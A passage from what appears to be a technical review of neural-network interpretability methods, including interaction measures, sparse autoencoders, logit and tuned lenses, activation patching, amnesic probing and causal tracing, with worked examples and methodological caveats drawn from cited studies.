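Another approach counts combinations of input parts that affect the answer. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, call these combinations interactions. To find them, they hide parts of an input and record the score for the correct answer, written v. With two parts, the interaction is

I(1, 2) = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

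Suppose the score for "dog" is 0 when a picture's ear and snout are both hidden, 1 when either is visible alone and 5 when both are visible. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, which is what the pair adds beyond the effects of the separate parts. For any set of parts S, the formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum covers every subset T of S, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of parts in S.

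Now suppose the score is 4 whenever at least one of the two parts is visible. The formula gives an effect of 4 for each part and −4 for their interaction. A single OR interaction with an effect of 4 describes this more simply. The researchers therefore divide each score between AND and OR interactions so that as few strong interactions as possible remain.

To apply this to a layer, they train a linear probe on the network's own classification task and use the probe's log-odds for the correct answer as v. In the two-bit network, a probe at layer 0 gives both answers equal odds, so every interaction is 0. At layer 1, the probe described earlier gives log-odds of 5 or −5. If hiding a bit means setting it to 0, then for the input (1, 1) the log-odds for the correct answer, "the bits are equal", are 5 with both bits visible, −5 with only one visible and 5 with neither. The interaction is 5 − (−5)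 − (−5) + 5 = 20, so it first appears at layer 1.

Real networks seem to rely on few interactions. Ten parts of a handwritten digit have 1,024 subsets, but only about 22 interactions per digit had a noticeable effect on the final answer. For small photographs, with 12 parts and 4,096 subsets, about 46 interactions did.

The paper then compares each layer's interactions with those of the final layer. It reports the total strength of the interactions that appear or disappear rather than their number. Suppose the final layer has interactions A and B with strengths of 4 and 2, and an earlier layer has A with a strength of 3 and C with a strength of 1. The overlap is 3, which is half of the final layer's total, so the earlier layer's completeness is 0.5. C is later forgotten, and it makes up 1 of the earlier layer's total strength of 4, so that layer's redundancy is 0.25. The remaining strength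 of 3 in the final layer is new.

Completeness usually began to rise in the early layers, while redundancy rose and then fell. The details depended on the network:

| Network and task | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, digits and photographs | gain the final interactions | gain the final interactions | mainly forget complex interactions |
| VGG-11 and a seven-layer network, photographs | have few useful interactions | gain the final interactions with little redundancy | change little |
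| BERT and DistilBERT, film reviews | have few useful interactions | gain the final interactions and many redundant ones | mainly forget redundant interactions |

Interactions among many parts were less stable when the researchers added noise to the input, and less likely to recur in other networks trained on the same task. The late layers of ResNet-20 and the two language models therefore seem to discard mostly unreliable patterns.

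These results come from small samples of 100 digits, 30 photographs and 50 ten-word sentences. Interactions also don't always correspond to recognisable concepts. In the photographs, the interacting parts were squares of 4 by 4 pixels, and an interaction between two squares has no obvious name. The measure also treats the final layer as the standard, so if a layer distinguishes breeds of dog but the task requires only the label "dog", the interactions that identify the breed may count as redundant.

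### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition by splitting a layer's vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder is a small network trained separately on a layer's representations. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, describe it with two equations:

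z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the layer's vector, z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The nonlinear function σ sets most features to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the set of features is called a dictionary.

In the example with two units, a dictionary of three features could separate dogs, cars and flowers. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, the dictionary at each layer has about 16,000 features. Researchers label the features after training the dictionary, often by having a language model describe the texts that activate each one, so they don't need to choose the concepts in advance.

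### Dating a feature's first appearance

Each layer has its own dictionary of features, so researchers have to match features between layers before they can say where a feature first appears. Laptev and colleagues compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each feature, they look for the closest match in the previous layer and in the outputs of the current layer's two components, the attention heads and the MLP, which processes each token separately.

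| Match in the previous layer | Match in a component | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| strong | weak | carried over |
| strong | strong | processed |
| weak | strong | newborn |
| weak | weak | unexplained |

They tested these matches on four datasets by recording which of a feature's possible predecessors were active at the same time as the feature. Gemma's 26 layers, numbered from 0, fell into three groups. In layers 0 to 5, many features had no active predecessor, so their origin was unclear. The pattern was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 onwards, an increasing share of features came from the previous layer, and fewer new features appeared after the MLP added a small burst of them around layer 18. By this method, most of the model's features have formed by a relative depth of about 0.7.

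In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six language models for those that respond to a single word and its variants. These features are close to surface properties, so they should appear early. In GPT2-Small, 91% of them were in the first of the 12 layers.

The same layer also had the highest turnover across all kinds of features. About 87% of its features had no close match in the second layer, compared with 16% between the second and third. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 83% and 52%, falling below 5% in later layers. Two features count as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.3. This allows an angle of up to about 73 degrees between them, so a feature can "persist" while changing direction considerably.

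The method can also make the opposite error. If a layer rotated its whole representation, every concept could remain present, but few features would match and the method would report thousands of births. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2 to 3% of features in a model of gene activity matched a feature in the next layer, and that no feature from the first layer survived past layer 11. The paper concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer, but the content may simply be moving to new directions. Comparing which inputs activate two features would help distinguish these possibilities, because that comparison does not depend on direction.

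A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, so researchers do not have to match features between layers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, each feature has a single activity level but a separate vector for each layer. A researcher can then look for the first layer where a feature's vector has a substantial length.

*fmxcoders* (2026) reports a fault in standard crosscoders that checks based on these lengths miss. Its improved version found 3 to 13 times as many features that a language model judged to have a coherent meaning. Part of the improvement comes from randomly hiding layers during training, which encourages features to spread over several layers. As a result, a feature could seem to begin at an earlier layer than it would if each layer had its own dictionary.

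### Why the counts change

The number of features depends first on the size of the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example in which cats and dogs each combine a shared "pet" component with one of their own. With one feature, the dictionary learns a blend that is active for both animals. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no feature is active for both. With three, it learns "pet", "cat" and "dog". A general concept of pets seems to disappear and return as the dictionary grows, although the layer stays the same.

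Larger dictionaries also contain features that are never active. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* cites a dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million were active. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of features that recurred ranged from 6% to 74%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary. If most of a layer's features do not recur, a change in the count between two layers may come from the autoencoders rather than the network.

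The count also depends on how a feature is defined. Cho and colleagues found 364 single-word features in GPT2-Small. Slightly stricter thresholds reduced this to 148, and allowing fragments of words raised it to 4,227. They also found that the share of such features was about 46 times as high in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, whose autoencoders had been trained differently. When they identified features by direction instead of activity, they found 2,872 in Llama, so the near absence of such features from the first Llama count was at least partly a result of the counting method.

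Finally, a feature counts as a recognisable concept only if its label is right. When a feature responded to a single word, the machine-written label included that word in only 64% of cases. Labels written by people may be biased too. In AlexNet, people agreed most about the units in the last convolutional layer, many of which represented objects with familiar names. A count of labelled concepts can therefore rise with depth partly because the concepts in later layers are easier to name.

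## Whether later layers use the content

A probe can recover half a bit of information about a from the hidden layer of the two-bit network, although the output unit does not use that information. Any measure that only observes a layer, such as a trained probe, a table of distances or a dictionary of features, may likewise find content that has no effect on what the network does.

The rest of the network normally reads a layer's activations. In the two-bit network, the rest is a single unit that computes OR minus AND. In a language model, it is a long stack of layers, so researchers approximate it or test it indirectly. Some use the logit lens, or a trained version of it, to read a prediction from an earlier layer. Others intervene on the layer's activations, which tests Harding's criterion of use and resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling.

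### The logit lens

In a transformer, the residual connections mean that

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where F_ℓ is the update that layer ℓ adds. The final vector is therefore h_ℓ plus all the later updates. To predict the next token, the model rescales the final vector, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability:

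logits = LayerNorm[h_ℓ + all later updates] W_U.

The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U.

The logit lens needs no training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method dates from 2020 and was first applied to GPT-2, where the predictions at successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

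The lens works only if the later updates roughly cancel out and the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Residual connections encourage shared coordinates but don't guarantee them. The two-bit network has no residual connections, and its output step subtracts the first hidden number (AND) from the second (OR). Applying this step to layer 0 gives b − a, which is correct for every input except (1, 0), so the answer seems three-quarters complete before the network has computed anything. If the OR unit came first in the hidden layer, the step would give a − b and fail on (0, 1) instead.

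Belrose and colleagues found comparable failures in real models. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence between the lens's average predictions and the model's was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the same divergence between a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size was 0.0068 bits.

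### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the later updates. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the later layers always add 3 to the score of "dog". At the current layer, one text gives "cat" a score of 2 and another gives it 4, while "dog" has 0 in both. The logit lens predicts "cat" for both texts. Adding the constant 3 gives the model's actual predictions, "dog" for the first text and "cat" for the second. (The example ignores the rescaling step.)

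Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, rather than a human label, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

The tuned lens is a trained probe, so it could rely on parts of the vector that later layers ignore. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's predictions most, then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered greatly to the lens also mattered to the model.

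Both lenses express a layer's content as a prediction of the next token. A layer may also hold information that later layers use in an intermediate step, such as the subject of a sentence whose verb has not yet appeared. This information need not make any particular next token more likely.

### Whether Llama passes through English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) used the logit lens to test whether language models translate other languages into English internally. They studied the Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", for the model to translate. The researchers chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents, so they could track the probabilities of "花" and "flower" directly.

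In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the predictions went through three phases:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Leading language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues favor the interpretation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language, and that English tokens lie closest to this form because English dominated the training data. The alternative is that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". To support their interpretation, they measured how much of each vector lies in directions that affect token scores. On a scale where a typical token's own output vector scores 100%, the measure stayed at around 20% until about layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of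 the vector in the English phase therefore did not affect the lens's output, and could hold the context and the target language.

They avoided the tuned lens, even though it predicts the output better. It is trained to predict the final Chinese token, so it could learn to convert an English-like vector directly into Chinese, which would hide the detour through English.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the two lenses with a third method on the same hidden states. This method fits a bell-shaped cluster of vectors for each language at each layer, then estimates which cluster a new vector belongs to. On exam questions in many languages, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clusters was largest in moderately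 multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, both gave English little probability in the late layers.

English was also a weaker competitor in Aya-23 and Apertus than in Llama-2 when all three models translated between other languages. The detour through English is therefore not a general feature of language models, and it probably depends heavily on a model's training mix. The clusters are not a neutral measure either, since they could reflect a language's script or how its text is split into tokens. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method gives a partial view, and that none directly reveals a single internal language.

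### Swapping activations between runs

All three methods observe the hidden states without changing them. Activation patching, a form of interchange intervention, tests how the later layers use a hidden state. A researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input, copies some activations from the source run into the target run, and computes the later layers from the changed activations.

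In this example from the two-bit network, the source input is (0, 1) and the target input is (1, 1). The target's hidden state is (1, 1) and its output is 0. Copying only the AND unit's value from the source changes the hidden state to (0, 1) and the output to 1. Copying only the OR unit's value changes nothing, because it is 1 in both runs. The AND unit therefore accounts for the difference in output between these two inputs.

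Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied patching to translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the last token's vector at one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts of this kind, the typical output depended on the layer:

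| Layer copied | Output | What the copied vector determined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | the output language and the concept |

The boundary between the last two rows is approximate. In the middle row, the vector already specifies Italian, but later layers still get the concept from the rest of the target prompt.

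In the same model and with the same kind of prompt, the logit lens shows English words from around the middle layer onwards. By then, the vector already determines which language the model will write in, so it holds more than the English word, as Wendler and colleagues' second reading predicts.

In a further test, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's vectors over prompts in several languages and inserted the average into the target run. Translation improved, and the same happened in six other models. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an unusable mixture, so the result is good evidence that languages share a representation. It does not show that the shared representation is language-neutral, because the average would work just as well if the model turned every input into English first.

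The order in which language and concept appear also depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues cite parallel work in which Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

Surveys of this literature differ in emphasis. *LinguaMap* (2026) describes the findings as evidence of internal "English-thinking". *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a model's English representations affected the code it wrote. That experiment shows that later layers use representations shared with English, but the effect could come from either "English-thinking" or a concept space biased towards English.

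### Removing a property

Instead of swapping a layer's content, a researcher can delete one property from it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used. For a single direction w of length 1, this means

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they gave the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measured how often it predicted the right word.

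Deleting any directions may do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT, which predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion. That figure is high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
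| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not reduce word accuracy. Removing grammatical relations reduced word accuracy the most, even though they had the lowest probe accuracy. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy was close to zero, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

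The phrase result applies only to one layer and one situation. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing phrase boundaries did more harm in the middle layers, around layers 5 to 7, than elsewhere. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and have little need for them at the end.

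Large effects need as much care as small ones. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, pointing from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE removes all the information that a linear probe could use, and in these tests it also needed only one direction per class. For grammatical relations, they obtained these word accuracies:

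| Method | Directions removed | After removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original method, repeated | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than removing grammatical relations, so the experiment provided no evidence that BERT uses them. The precise methods do provide such evidence, but the loss is about 7 to 15 points instead of 85. Most of the damage in the original experiment came from deleting other content.

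### Changing what the symbols mean

Removal experiments start from a probe, and a powerful probe can compute a property that the model itself never computed. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) introduces a control for this problem. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language with five commands that move a robot forward on a grid, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up a marker. Before each program, the training text gave five examples of a starting grid and the resulting final grid, but never the grids in between.

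After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples. While it wrote, probes predicted three facts about the robot after each command: its direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

A probe could score highly even if the model's activations contained only a list of the starting grids and the commands so far, because the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from that list. If so, a probe should learn different meanings for the same commands just as easily. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the model and its activations unchanged, reassigned the commands' meanings, recalculated where the robot would be, and trained new probes to predict the results. One version swapped left and right. The other reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right",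 for example, meant "move forward".

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe scored highest with the original meanings, so Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of the symbols. Stronger probes scored higher with false meanings, so a score of 82.3% on its own would greatly overstate the model's contribution.

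The larger gap in the last column is harder to interpret than the smaller one. Under the reassigned meanings, four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction is harder to work out from any list of commands. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because it mostly produces a mirror image of the same path, but that image is also easy to derive from the original path, which would make the gap small even if the model tracked the robot well. The prompt also includes the final grids, which fit only the original meanings, so even a simple record of the prompt could produce both gaps by helping the original probe more.

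In the second half of training, the linear probe's score rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs (R² = 0.90). This makes it plausible that the model uses the robot's state, but the researchers changed only the labels, never the activations, so they did not test whether it does. They also averaged the activations over all layers, so the result does not show at which layer the robot's state appears.

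### Where content is readable and where it acts

Probes and interventions can point to different depths in the same network. Elazar and colleagues found that when BERT had to guess hidden words, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. When the words were visible, probes could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, and removal did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. Tenney and colleagues described BERT as a pipeline in which parts of speech come early.

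Different interventions can also give conflicting results. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", then restores the original activations one location at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer "Seattle", the layer carries the fact. On average, the effects were largest in the early-to-middle layers, so the researchers edited the weights in those layers to change what the model stated.

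In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, the standard choice for editing, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

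These figures are less dramatic than they look because editing succeeded on average at least 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, and the best layer to edit need not be the one where the fact normally enters the vector.

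Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, combined patching and probes in two versions of Llama with 32 layers. A typical question asked which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor. A second question replaced "vasoconstrictor" with "bronchoconstrictor", which made the other compound correct. They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured

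effect = (patched − second run) / (first run − second run),

where each term is the score of the first question's answer minus the score of the alternative. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the first answer.

Copying the tokens that name the drug class had an effect only in about the first ten layers, and the effect was strongest for tokens in the middle of the name. But a linear probe on the summed vectors of all the name's tokens could distinguish drugs that activate a receptor from drugs that block it almost perfectly at every layer, and even in the embeddings. Probes on single tokens were close to chance. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a drug class is spread over several tokens.

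A probe could get perfect scores without any knowledge of drugs, because each class had one fixed name, such as "adrenergic alpha-agonists", and recognising the phrase was enough. Comparing the probe results with patching is more informative. Probes can read the class name from its own tokens at every layer, but after about ten layers, patching those tokens no longer affects the answer. By then, later tokens have probably received the information needed for the answer, and nothing downstream uses the copy that remains at the original tokens.

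### What interventions can miss or create

An intervention can push a network into a state that no real input produces. In the two-bit network, copying the AND unit's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives the contradictory hidden state (1, 0) and an output of −1. Each hidden value is normal, but the combination never occurs on real inputs, so the output isn't evidence of how the network handles them. Adding random noise or deleting hundreds of directions carries the same risk. For this reason, Khwaja and colleagues replaced words instead of adding noise, and in some tests Belrose and colleagues replaced part of a vector with the corresponding part from another text. Swaps like these keep each part realistic, but the combination may not be.

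A network may also have a backup. Suppose the two-bit network had two identical copies of its hidden layer, calculated OR minus AND from each, and output the larger result. Switching off either copy alone would leave every answer correct, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither, but switching off both would make every output 0.

Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt that information from traces that a linear probe could not detect. An intervention that has no effect is therefore much weaker evidence than one that has a specific effect and passes its controls.

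Changing several layers at once makes a backup component less likely to hide an effect, but it also makes the effect harder to locate. Khwaja and colleagues found that restoring the MLP output of a single layer did very little, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. The effect at the drug-class tokens then reached 0.76, but ten layers are almost a third of the network.
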